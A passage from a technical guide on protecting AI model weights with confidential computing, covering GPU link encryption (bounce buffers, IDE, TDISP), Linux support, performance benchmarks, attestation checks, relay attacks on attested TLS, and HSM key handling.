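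DMTF still maintains the older versions of SPDM, which remain in use, and released versions 1.2.4 and 1.3.3 in October 2025. These small updates can change the protocol's behaviour to fix security flaws, so a device described as supporting SPDM 1.2 may not have the latest fixes. The developer should check which version the GPU and driver negotiate, and ask NVIDIA which fixes its firmware includes. The SPDM specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, 2026).

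## Encrypting the link between processor and GPU

After the SPDM handshake, the driver in the developer's VM shares secret keys with the GPU, but the weights still have to cross PCI Express. The host's software can read any memory the VM shares with a device. A technician can also fit an interposer, a board that records traffic, between the GPU and its connector. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that such recorders are common because engineers use them to debug new chips.

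A GPU normally reads and writes memory without the processor's help, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The IOMMU, the hardware that limits DMA, at first lets the GPU reach only the pages that the VM has marked as shared, so the GPU can't fetch the weights from the VM's private memory.

Model weights can be encrypted on their way from the VM to the GPU in two ways. With bounce buffers, software in the VM encrypts the weights and puts them in shared memory, where the GPU reads them. With IDE and TDISP, hardware at each end of the link encrypts the traffic, and the GPU reads the VM's private memory directly.

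### One block of weights through a bounce buffer

Suppose the inference server has a 4 MB block of unencrypted weights in the VM's private memory.

1. The driver splits the block into about eight pieces, encrypts each one, and writes the results to a bounce buffer in shared memory.
2. The driver tells the GPU where the buffer is.
3. A copy engine in the GPU reads the encrypted pieces over PCI Express.
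4. The copy engine checks and decrypts each piece, then writes the weights to the GPU's protected memory.

The host and the interposer see only encrypted data. Results return by the same route. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* confirmed that software does the cryptographic work on the VM's side. While 8.25 GiB moved from the GPU to the VM, OpenSSL made 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of a bounce buffer.

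The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It encrypts a message and produces a tag, a checksum that nobody can forge without the key. If the host changes one bit in the buffer, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails with an error.

Each message also needs a different initialisation vector (IV), a 96-bit number. AES-GCM turns the key and the IV into a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the data by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Reusing an IV with the same key would produce the same stream. If the stream is 1011, the data 0110 becomes 1101 and the data 0011 becomes 1000. The host could XOR the two encrypted values to get 0101, which is also the XOR of the two original values and shows where they differ, without knowing the key.

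Changing the IV with each message also prevents replay. The driver and the GPU each count messages, and the receiver uses its own count to check the tag. If the host resends message 41 when message 43 is due, the check fails.

The software eventually has to replace the keys because the supply of IVs is limited. Presumably only part of each IV counts messages, since nobody could send 2^96 of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces the keys automatically. But NVIDIA's (2025) release notes from the same month, August, list key rotation as unsupported for single Blackwell GPUs and for Protected PCIe, a mode for eight Hopper GPUs. In Protected PCIe mode, running out of IVs crashes the application. Restarting the VM creates new keys, so a developer whose server runs for months should plan for restarts unless its driver version supports rotation.

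### Encryption in the link hardware

IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) moves AES-GCM into the ports at the two ends of the link. The sending port encrypts each PCI Express packet's data just before transmission, and the receiving port checks and decrypts it. Most of the header stays readable so that switches can route the packet, which means an interposer can still see packet sizes and timing. IDE protects only PCI Express, so it does not stop attacks on the processor's memory bus, which a later section covers.

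An IDE stream is an encrypted connection between two ports. A link stream covers all the traffic between two directly connected ports. A selective stream connects two ports that may have switches between them, and its packets stay encrypted as they pass through those switches. If the developer's server has a switch between the processor and the GPU, that switch must support forwarding IDE packets.

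Each stream has separate keys and counters for writes, requests that need a reply, and replies in each direction, making six keys in all. They must be separate because PCI Express allows some kinds of packet to overtake others, and with a single counter the receiver would treat every overtaking packet as an attack.

The keys reach the ports as follows:

1. The platform's security manager, a protected component outside the host's operating system, opens an SPDM session with the GPU. The host's Linux relays the messages through a mailbox in the GPU's configuration registers but can't read the encrypted ones.
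2. The security manager sends the GPU its keys in `KEY_PROG` messages and installs matching keys in the processor's port.
3. It sends `K_SET_GO` messages to start the encryption.

The driver inside the VM opens the SPDM session when bounce buffers are used. With IDE, the security manager opens it, and the VM has to get the identity of the device at the other end from the security manager.

IDE alone doesn't make a GPU safe to use. The host still decides which VM gets the GPU and how to configure it, and the ports would encrypt traffic even if the GPU were badly configured.

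### How a VM admits a device

TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), a chapter of the PCI Express specification, gives the VM control over that decision. *PCI/TSM* (Williams, 2025) describes it as a way to extend a confidential VM's trust boundary to a device. The platform's security manager sends requests to a device security manager, which on a GPU would be part of the trusted firmware. The two managers handle interfaces, each of which is a whole device or a share of one.

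An interface is always in one of four states:

| State | Configuration | Access to the VM's private memory | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host can change it | None | CONFIG_LOCKED, when the VM requests a lock |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | Fixed, while the VM inspects it | None | RUN, when the VM accepts the device |
| RUN | Fixed | Allowed | CONFIG_UNLOCKED after an unlock request, ERROR after a fault |
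| ERROR | No longer trustworthy | None | CONFIG_UNLOCKED, once the security manager stops the interface |

The lock has to come before the inspection. Otherwise the host could wait until the VM had approved the configuration and then change it.

While the device is in CONFIG_LOCKED, the VM reads the device's interface report. The report lists the device's MMIO ranges, the addresses through which a processor reaches a device's registers and memory. The VM compares these ranges with the addresses the host has set up. Without this check, a hostile host could map a GPU register's address to ordinary shared memory and read any secret the driver wrote there.

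The VM should also check the device's certificates and measurements at this point. In *coco/TSM* (K.V, 2026), a series of Linux patches for Arm processors, the host supplies this evidence and the security manager supplies hashes of it. The VM checks the evidence against the hashes, checks the MMIO mappings, and enables DMA only after attestation succeeds. The host can therefore store the bulky evidence, but the VM would detect any changes to it.

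AMD's Linux patches, described in Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM*, give each TDISP device two control files inside the VM. Writing the security manager's name to `tsm/lock` locks the device, and writing 1 to `tsm/accept` moves it to RUN. The administrator then loads the device's driver. Kardashevskiy's plan leaves certificates and measurements to a later phase, so a VM with only these patches could accept a GPU without having seen either, and a successful `accept` does not show that anyone has authenticated the GPU.

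A device leaves RUN only through an explicit unlock or an event that puts it in ERROR, according to *Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support*, another proposed Linux patch. Such events include the failure of the device's IDE stream and a change to a locked setting, such as when the host moves the device's address ranges. An ordinary bug can also be the cause. One of Kardashevskiy's patches stops Linux from writing needlessly to the register that switches a device's memory access on and off, presumably because a stray write could end the RUN state. A hostile host and a buggy driver would look the same to the developer, since in either case the GPU stops and the VM has to lock, check and accept it again.

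### The same block through IDE and TDISP

Once the GPU is in RUN, the 4 MB block takes a shorter route:

1. The driver gives the GPU the block's address in private memory.
2. The GPU sends read requests with a marker called the T bit, which identifies them as coming from an accepted interface.
3. The processor's port checks the packets, and the IOMMU confirms that this GPU may read this VM's private memory.
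4. The processor fetches the block, and its port encrypts the replies.
5. The GPU's port checks and decrypts the replies, and the GPU stores the weights.

The block is not copied through shared memory, and no program has to encrypt it. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect avoiding those copies to give higher performance than bounce buffers.

### Why the host's Linux must not hold the keys

A Linux driver on the host could in principle generate and install the IDE keys, which would stop an outsider with an interposer but not the hosting firm's staff. The staff control the host's Linux, so they could copy the keys, record the traffic and decrypt the weights.

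*PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) gives another reason. A confidential VM will later need to check whether the device at the other end is genuine, and it can't rely on the host for this. The security manager can tell the VM whether it is if the manager authenticated the device and installed the keys. Williams adds that there is a practical obstacle, because only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to install keys in the processor's port.

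The security manager is firmware in a separate coprocessor on AMD servers and the TDX module on Intel servers, where Intel calls the extension TDX Connect. The developer already trusts the TDX module to isolate and measure the VM, so letting it hold the link keys adds no new party to trust, though it adds code that could have flaws.

### Three flaws in the IDE specification

In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) described three flaws in the IDE standard itself, so a product can follow the standard correctly and still have them.

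| Flaw | Condition | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | The receiving port doesn't fully check packet order | An attacker reorders packets, and the receiver uses old data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | A request times out, and a new request reuses its tag, the number that matches replies to requests | The receiver accepts a reply that belongs to a different request |
| CVE-2025-9614 | A device moves to a new owner before the port has cleared the old packets or changed the keys | Writes from the previous owner take effect in the new owner's session |

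AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates each flaw 1.8 out of 10 (low severity) because the attacker needs physical or privileged local access, has to create unusual traffic patterns, and gains little direct control. But the rating rests on the assumption that few people have such access. The developer's likely attacker is the hosting firm or an intruder with the firm's passwords, and either may have it, so the developer should treat the flaws as more than low severity.

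AMD and Intel list themselves as affected, and AMD names its EPYC 9005 processors as possibly affected. NVIDIA lists itself as not affected, but the developer's system could still be affected because the port at the other end of the link belongs to the processor.

PCI-SIG, the industry body behind PCI Express, has drafted a correction called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". It will be part of versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the specification, and manufacturers can also apply it to 5.x systems. The CERT Coordination Center warns that operating systems and applications may not detect an attack, because IDE works below them. A developer who moves to IDE should therefore find out which firmware version contains the correction and set the verifier's policy to require at least that version. A bounce buffer doesn't depend on IDE, so these flaws don't affect it.

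### Linux support

Linux gained link encryption in version 6.19. Williams submitted it in December 2025 with support for AMD processors only, although three vendors had written implementations. It covers the host's side, authenticating devices and encrypting the link, but it doesn't let a confidential VM accept a device. The rest has come as separate proposals, several of which share the title *PCI/TSM*, after the part of Linux that they extend:

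- **February 2026.** Kardashevskiy posted the AMD patches that let a VM lock, accept and unlock a device. The host's support for private DMA belongs to the next phase of the plan.
- **March 2026.** Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, posted 31 patches for TDX Connect. They set up the SPDM session and IDE but don't yet let a TDX virtual machine accept a device. Xu aimed for Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive".
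- **April 2026.** K.V posted the Arm patches as a request for comments, along with a companion series for the host.
- **May 2026.** The maintainers of Linux's TDX code accepted a small part of the Intel work, a `tdx_host` device on which later features can build, as the Linux kernel's *coco/tdx-host* records.
- **July 2026.** Reviewers were still commenting on Xu's March patches, including Tng (2026), who was trying to follow the design of that same device.

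The Linux kernel had reached the second test version of 7.4 by 8 November (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc2*). It is unclear whether 7.3 or 7.4 includes TDX Connect or the VM's side of TDISP, so a builder should check the source code of the kernel in use. The `tdx-host` directory alone is weak evidence of support, because the basic device was added first. The file `tdx-host.c` should also contain functions that set up IDE streams. Inside the VM, the device's directory should contain the `tsm/lock` and `tsm/accept` files.

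Other hypervisors can support TDISP before Linux does. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* describes a demonstration on 18 November 2026 in which a confidential VM used TDISP with Azure Boost, Microsoft's own network hardware. The VM transferred data at up to 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) without bounce buffers. The demonstration shows that TDISP works with TDX, but it used a network device, not a GPU.

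### What can be deployed now

On NVIDIA GPUs, bounce buffers are still the practical choice. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an alternative for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the same document they describe it as a future feature. The Blackwell benchmark, dated June 2026, found that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system it tested.

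| GPUs in one VM | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU | Bounce buffer | Not applicable |
| Eight Hopper GPUs (Protected PCIe mode) | Bounce buffer | NVLink, unencrypted |
| One Blackwell GPU (B200 or RTX PRO 6000) | Bounce buffer | Not applicable |
| Up to eight Blackwell GPUs (HGX B200 or B300) | Bounce buffer | NVLink, encrypted |

NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, and some servers may also use it to copy weights. Protected PCIe mode protects PCI Express but not NVLink, so someone who tapped the NVLink connections inside the server could read this traffic. The developer in the example has several GPUs and doesn't fully trust the people near them, so an HGX B200 or B300 is the better choice.

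The multi-GPU Blackwell mode appeared in NVIDIA's white paper in August 2025, but that month's release notes listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per VM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) gives the current limit as eight per VM. The release notes for the exact driver version are a better basis for planning than the white paper, which describes some features before anyone can use them.

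Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data straight into a GPU's memory. When a model is spread over several servers, data moving between their GPUs has to pass through the processor at each end. The benchmark didn't measure this overhead. The direct route could work again if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP.

### How much speed the encryption costs

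Two authors at the company Confidential.ai ran the benchmark on a single server with an Intel Xeon processor and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice with the same disks, model files and GPUs, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and whether the VM ran under TDX. They didn't measure how long attestation or VM startup took, and they didn't test the security.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
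|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% less output |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% less output |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8% and 3.6% less output in two sessions |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 14.4% less output |
| Eight GPUs, training in 16-bit precision | Steps 11–13% longer |

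SGLang, a program that serves language models, normally copies each new token (a word or part of one) back from the GPU while the GPU starts on the next. In confidential mode, the copy through the bounce buffer makes SGLang wait, so the GPU sits idle between tokens, which causes the large loss in the first row. The patch moves the copy to a separate thread. The first two rows somewhat overstate the patch's effect because they use different models, and a fixed delay slows a small model proportionally more. But in the benchmark, the patches also cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matches normal mode.

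Confidential mode also delays the submission of work to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. In a test with vLLM, another serving program, eight simultaneous requests produced 1,772 tokens per second in normal mode and 1,179 in confidential mode. Each step generates one token per request, so a step took about 4.5 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.8 in confidential mode, a difference of about 2.3. At 12 microseconds each, roughly 185 submissions per step account for nearly all of that difference. CUDA graphs, which record many GPU operations and submit them together, remove most of the delay. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without graphs and 1.04 times as long with them.

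With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It lowered the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%. For the operation that combines results from all GPUs, the benchmark lists a 10% loss, but its bandwidth figures of 185 and 156 GB/s imply a loss of nearly 16%. Encryption affects short answers most because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is only 256 tokens long. With 2,048 tokens, the loss in the same series fell to 1.1%. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so small differences between them mean little.

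Loading the weights is slower too. One processor core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads doesn't help; with 16 threads, the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. At 10 GB/s, 100 GB of weights take 10 seconds to load, compared with about 2 seconds at the normal 51.6 GB/s. Elsewhere the benchmark lists 3.5 GB/s for confidential transfers, with no explanation for the difference. At that speed, loading would take 29 seconds. Either delay is tolerable for a server that loads its model once and keeps it in GPU memory, but a server that keeps moving parts of the model in and out would be slowed each time.

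NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. Its test ran Qwen3.5-397B on an HGX B300 with a similarly patched version of SGLang. Across the 14 combinations of load and prompt length it lists, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. The 98% is therefore close to the best case, and 96% would be a fairer summary. NVIDIA also measured the time to the first token but left it out of its results table. In the benchmark's unpatched Qwen3-8B test, that delay rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds at the highest load.

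Both tests suggest a loss of a few percent for a well-configured server with fairly long answers. If the developer sees a loss of a third, the serving software is the likely cause. Low GPU utilisation and low power draw are further evidence of this, because they mean the GPU is waiting. A GPU can also stay in a bad state after an earlier test, which once made a 2% loss look like 16%, so the developer should reboot the server before measuring.

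## Checking the evidence and tying it to the right machine

The developer's verifier now has a TDX quote, an event log, a public key and a report from each GPU. All of it arrived through the hosting firm's network, so any part could be forged. The verifier checks the quote first because software in the VM collected the GPU reports, and there is no reason to trust that software until the quote passes.

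### The checks in order

| Check | What the verifier does | False conclusion if it skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Follows the signatures from the quote to its own copy of Intel's root key | A quote written by an ordinary program came from an Intel processor |
| Revocation | Looks for each certificate in Intel's current revocation lists | A machine is trustworthy after someone has extracted its key |
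| Nonce and public key | Recalculates REPORTDATA | An old quote describes the machine today, or the host's key belongs to the VM |
| Firmware status | Looks up the processor and TDX module versions in Intel's list | The isolation works, although a published attack defeats that version |
| Debug flag | Requires debug mode to be off | The host can't read the VM's memory |
| Measurements | Compares MRTD and the RTMRs with reference values | The VM booted the developer's image |
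| Log replay | Recalculates the registers from the log before applying rules to its entries | The log lists what booted, although the host has edited it |
| GPU mode | Requires confidential mode to be on and CC DevTools to be off | The GPU keeps the host out |
| GPU measurements | Compares the hashes with NVIDIA's signed lists | The GPU runs approved firmware |

Each GPU report also needs the first three checks, with NVIDIA's certificates, before the verifier can rely on its contents.

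Checking firmware status takes the most judgement. Intel publishes signed files that mark each set of versions as up to date, out of date, revoked, or safe only if the operator changes a firmware setting or the VM's software includes its own protection. The developer should decide in advance which statuses to accept. When Intel marks a version as out of date, every server that still runs it can fail attestation on the same day, even though nothing on those servers has changed.

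The verifier can accept Intel's files from anyone, even the host, because Intel signs them. But an old file still has a valid signature, so the verifier must also check the dates. Otherwise the host could supply a revocation list from before Intel revoked the host's certificate.

Verifiers in real products have got some of these checks wrong. Keylime had a hardcoded nonce, so an attacker with full control of a monitored machine could replay old evidence (Vulners, *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*). *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs, could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data. A genuine report made for another purpose could then have passed.

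Neither mistake shows up in normal operation, so the developer should send the verifier pieces of evidence that are wrong in one field at a time and confirm that it rejects each one.

### Combining the processor's and the GPUs' evidence

Evidence can mislead even when every part is genuine, if the parts don't belong together. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes such a flaw in Constellation, which runs clusters of confidential VMs. The evidence tied a connection's public key to a machine's TPM but not to its PCR values. An insider at the cloud provider could set up a new machine, present it as not yet set up, and add it to a customer's cluster while keeping control of it.

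The same thing can happen with a processor and a GPU. Suppose the verifier sends the nonce 4821. The VM on server A puts 4821 in its quote, and the hosting firm forwards the number to a well-configured GPU in server B, which signs it too. Both reports are valid and fresh, but the VM on server A may be using a GPU with its protections off. The nonce shows that both devices signed after the request, but not that they are connected. A later section covers an experiment in which researchers reused another machine's GPU report in this way.

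In current designs, software in the VM makes the connection between the two:

1. The approved driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU and fetches its report inside that session.
2. The VM checks that the same GPU identity signed the session and the report.
3. The VM adds a hash of all the GPU reports to REPORTDATA.
4. The verifier confirms from the measurements that the VM runs the approved software, then recalculates the hash from the GPU reports it received.

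The formula for REPORTDATA becomes:

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label || nonce || public key || hash of GPU reports)

If the hosting firm substitutes server B's report before it reaches the verifier, the hash no longer matches. With eight GPUs, the verifier should also check that the reports come from eight different identities, so that one good GPU can't supply reports for the others.

Meta has the VM check the GPU, and the phone relies on the approved VM image to have done so. This keeps the phone's software simple, but Meta has to release a new image to change the GPU policy. According to Meta, the host passes NVIDIA's reference values to the VM at boot. The host can't alter the signed values, but it could supply values for an old firmware version. Meta's hard-coded firmware versions should prevent that.

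Both designs depend on the driver and the attestation code in the image. With TDISP, the TDX module authenticates the GPU and installs the link keys, so the VM can check that the evidence belongs to the device at the other end of the encrypted link. This makes a mistake in the VM's driver less likely to pair the VM with the wrong GPU. The VM still has to send the GPU's evidence to the verifier. Neither design shows where the GPU is. In principle the host could forward the traffic to a GPU in another building, although the weights would still reach only a genuine GPU that had passed the checks.

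### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA makes a single "key-release authority" responsible for the reference values, the verifier's policy, the key-release policy and the HSM's configuration. It also warns that its design doesn't protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. The developer should therefore require at least two people to approve a policy change.

| Verifier | Trust | Privacy | Availability |
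|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | Adds no outside party, but the developer's mistakes go unnoticed | Nobody else sees the evidence | The developer has to keep it running, but stored copies of the vendors' lists can carry it through a short outage |
| The chip maker's | The maker judges its own chips and must also run the service correctly | The maker can learn which machines run which images, and when | An outage stops new VMs from getting the key |
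| The cloud provider's | The provider judges its own machines | The provider learns little that it doesn't already know | Probably fails together with the servers it checks |

A verifier run by the hosting firm would defeat the purpose in the developer's case, because the firm could approve a bad machine and the key broker could not detect this.

The chip maker's service is a more reasonable choice, since the developer already depends on the maker's hardware. But for weights worth stealing, the developer's own verifier looks best. Intel and NVIDIA both publish verification software, so the developer doesn't have to write the cryptographic checks. The developer could also require approval from two independent verifiers. That would catch a mistake in one of them, but an outage at either would block key release.

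The verifier's signed result must include the VM's public key, no matter who runs the verifier. Otherwise the host could wait for a good result and then give the broker a different key.

### Reaching the wrong machine

The customers who send prompts have a further problem. A customer's software may check a genuine VM's evidence and then encrypt the prompt to some other machine. The connection usually runs over TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, which resembles an SPDM session:

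1. The client sends a nonce and its Diffie–Hellman value.
2. The server replies with its own value. Both sides calculate a shared secret and derive handshake keys from it.
3. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far and a final checksum, all encrypted with a handshake key.
4. Both sides derive application keys, which protect the prompts and answers, from the shared secret and the messages up to that checksum.

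Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. The server can produce the evidence before the handshake, during it (typically alongside the certificate in step 3) or after it.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports diversion attacks on the first two arrangements. In these attacks, the client reaches a machine that has valid evidence but isn't the one it wanted. A talk at the software conference FOSDEM (2026) traced this to evidence that doesn't include the server's hostname, when there is also no ordinary web certificate to prove it. An attacker can then redirect the client to another data centre that runs the same image, perhaps one where the attacker can access the hardware.

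Checking an ordinary certificate as well as the evidence helps against outsiders, but less against the provider, which decides where each job runs. *Move fast, make shit* points out that a provider that has extracted one machine's secrets can send a chosen target's jobs to that machine. The customer could accept only processors on a known list, but would need a trustworthy source for the list, and the compromised machine might be on it.

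### The formal analysis of relay attacks

In a relay attack, the attacker passes on a genuine VM's evidence while the client encrypts its data to the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for such attacks when the server attests during the handshake. They used ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, searches a formal model for attacks. Their model extends an earlier model of TLS 1.3 and includes a fix for diversion attacks, so any attack ProVerif finds is a separate problem. It covers Diffie–Hellman handshakes in which only the server proves its identity.

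The researchers asked whether a piece of evidence belongs to one connection only. In symbols:

for all ev, x, y: Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y) ⟹ x = y

If a client and a server both complete a connection with the same evidence ev, then the client's secret x must equal the server's secret y. If the client holds 58 and the genuine VM holds 91, someone is sitting between them. The researchers tested this for three secrets:

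| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Diffie–Hellman shared secret | The two public values |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | The complete first message from each side |
| 3 | The client's application key | Everything up to the server's final checksum |

Reaching level 3 implies reaching the other two. Only level 3 protects the prompt, because the client's handshake key encrypts only the client's final checksum.

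Researchers tested seven values that the VM could put in a field such as REPORTDATA. The client creates an attestation nonce for the evidence, separate from the nonce that TLS already uses. The early exporter is a value both sides derive from the client's first message.

| Value in the evidence | Where the researchers found it | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally | None |
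| Attestation nonce | No system named | None |
| Early exporter | No system named | 1 |
| Server's public key | No system named | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system named | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated specification | None |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose authors withdrew a later version in July 2026 | 1 |

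None of the seven reached level 3. Sardar and colleagues report that their own improved method, which also changes the server's signature message, reached level 2. They think level 3 may be impossible during the handshake without further assumptions. The server sends the evidence in step 3, before the final checksum exists, so the evidence can't cover everything the application key depends on.

### What the attacker needs

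If the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker needs no secret from the VM. The attacker can forward the client's nonce to a genuine VM, as the hosting firm's program did in the earlier REPORTDATA example.

If the evidence includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. An attacker who has it can complete their own Diffie–Hellman exchange with the client, forward the VM's evidence and sign the handshake as if they were the VM. Sardar and colleagues stress that this doesn't require physical access. A software bug could leak the key, as could an operator who supplies it to the VM from outside. The VM could also generate a predictable key. CVE-2025-62626, for example, made some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while reporting success, although nobody has shown that this exposed an attested TLS key.

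An attacker with a stolen private key can impersonate a server in ordinary TLS too, so the finding is narrower than some coverage suggested. Sardar (2026) responds in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that attestation that fails under the same condition adds little and gives a false sense of security. That seems fair where the key can leak without the rest of the VM being compromised, but an attacker who controls the whole VM can already read the prompts and doesn't need a relay.

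Sardar also notes that Trail of Bits' audit of Private Processing missed the relay attacks and used no formal methods. In that audit, however, Hess and colleagues did include the underlying danger, theft of the attested TLS key, among their threat scenarios. Kolga and Albers (2026) also single out this key in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* and propose the SVSM as the remedy.

Like the sixth method, the developer's key release puts a nonce and a public key in the evidence. Relaying is less of a threat here because the broker encrypts the weight-decryption key directly to that public key, so a relayed quote is useless without the private key. The VM should therefore generate a new key pair for each request and erase the private key once the weight-decryption key has arrived.

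### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors' responses

The researchers reported the flaw in October 2025. The flaw in Cocos AI is listed as CVE-2026-33697, published in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers say their finding also applies to the other systems.

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in December 2025 and published an advisory in March 2026 |
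| Contrast | Published an advisory on relay attacks in July 2026 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Declared vulnerable and archived in July 2026 |
| Privasys, a maker of attested TLS software | Acknowledged the flaw in July 2026 and moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake in September |
| Private Processing | Meta's updated specification adds the server's public key to the evidence |

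Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the limitations and sets out a plan to address them. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's Private Processing vulnerable, but Meta revised its white paper in October, after that assessment.

They also argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because published hardware attacks score between 2.5 and 5.9. The comparison is shaky because two physical attacks on their list have no score. Their count of 14 published entries also needs care. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and the highest-scoring entry concerns Contrast policies that miss some image substitutions, which seems unrelated to when a server attests.

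Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines claiming that confidential computing is broken. He points out that the research assumes sound hardware and attacks only how a protocol uses the evidence. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative that attests each VM first, gives it a secret, and builds the connection from that secret. This can work, but getting the secret to the right VM requires the same careful binding.

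### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers recommend waiting until the handshake is over. Both sides can then calculate an exporter value, a number derived from the secrets of that particular connection. In the design presented at the IETF (2026), the VM's evidence includes:

report data = Hash(server's public key || exporter value)

Suppose an attacker with the stolen private key has one connection to the client and another to the VM. The first connection might give the exporter value 58 and the second 91. The VM's evidence covers 91 but the client expects 58, so the check fails. The VM can also attest again on the same connection, which is useful if it stays open for hours.

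*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) listed no known attacks on this approach as of April. The researchers believe it can reach level 3, but Sardar is also an author of the proposal, and a lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof. In practice, an application might also use the connection before attestation has succeeded. Paul Wouters asked how to prevent this, according to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT*. The customer's software has to hold back the prompt until attestation succeeds.

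The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group has two competing protocol proposals. *Application Layer Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) puts attestation after the handshake, while *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) puts it inside the handshake and allows attesting again later. Sardar and colleagues object that the second proposal's evidence doesn't depend on a shared secret. They accept that its later attestation may stop relay attacks, but in that case they see no reason to keep the attestation inside the handshake. The advantage of keeping it is presumably that a connection with bad evidence never opens.

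The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page shows that by September 2026 the group had adopted only a document on use cases and security goals. Both protocols were still individual proposals. According to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes, only 7 of the 26 people who answered a poll at the March meeting had read the latest draft of the in-handshake proposal.

A builder therefore has no finished standard to follow and should ask the vendor which connection secret the evidence covers. The builder can also open two connections to the same VM, present the evidence from one on the other, and check that the client refuses it.

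## Choosing the hardware security module

Once the verifier approves the VM, the key broker needs the key for the model weights. If the developer keeps that key in an encrypted file on the broker's server, software has to load the key into ordinary memory to use it, and an administrator or intruder could copy it from there.

An HSM keeps the key inside its own hardware and does the cryptography there. Programs send it data and get back the result. Someone who breaks into the broker's server can misuse a non-exportable key while they have access, but can't copy it. The HSM also stores rules with each key, such as which operations it allows and who may request them. If its sensors detect that someone has opened the case, it erases the keys.

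HSMs also divide authority between people. The administrator who updates the firmware normally can't use the keys, and restoring a backup may take several people with smart cards. The HSM can enforce this by splitting the secret that protects the backup. Suppose the secret is 42. The HSM picks a random number, 17, and gives card x the value (42 + 17x) mod 101, so the first three cards hold 59, 76 and 93. Anyone with the first two cards can recover the 17 (76 − 59) and then the 42 (59 − 17), and any other pair works too. A single card reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits it equally well.

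### Why the weights' key has to leave the HSM

With a non-exportable key, the HSM would have to decrypt the whole model and send the weights to the VM, which would be slow for hundreds of gigabytes. A non-exportable key would also protect only the key, while the weights, which are what a thief wants, would still end up in the VM.

The developer therefore makes this key exportable, but only in wrapped form, encrypted by the HSM to the VM's public key. Once the VM has unwrapped the key, it is ordinary data in the VM's memory, with no tamper sensors or usage rules to protect it. The HSM can refuse later requests, but it can't recall a copy or record how it is used. The developer can limit the damage by using a separate key for each version of the model, so that a leaked key decrypts only one file. Any master key that encrypts other keys should stay non-exportable.

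### The four levels of FIPS 140

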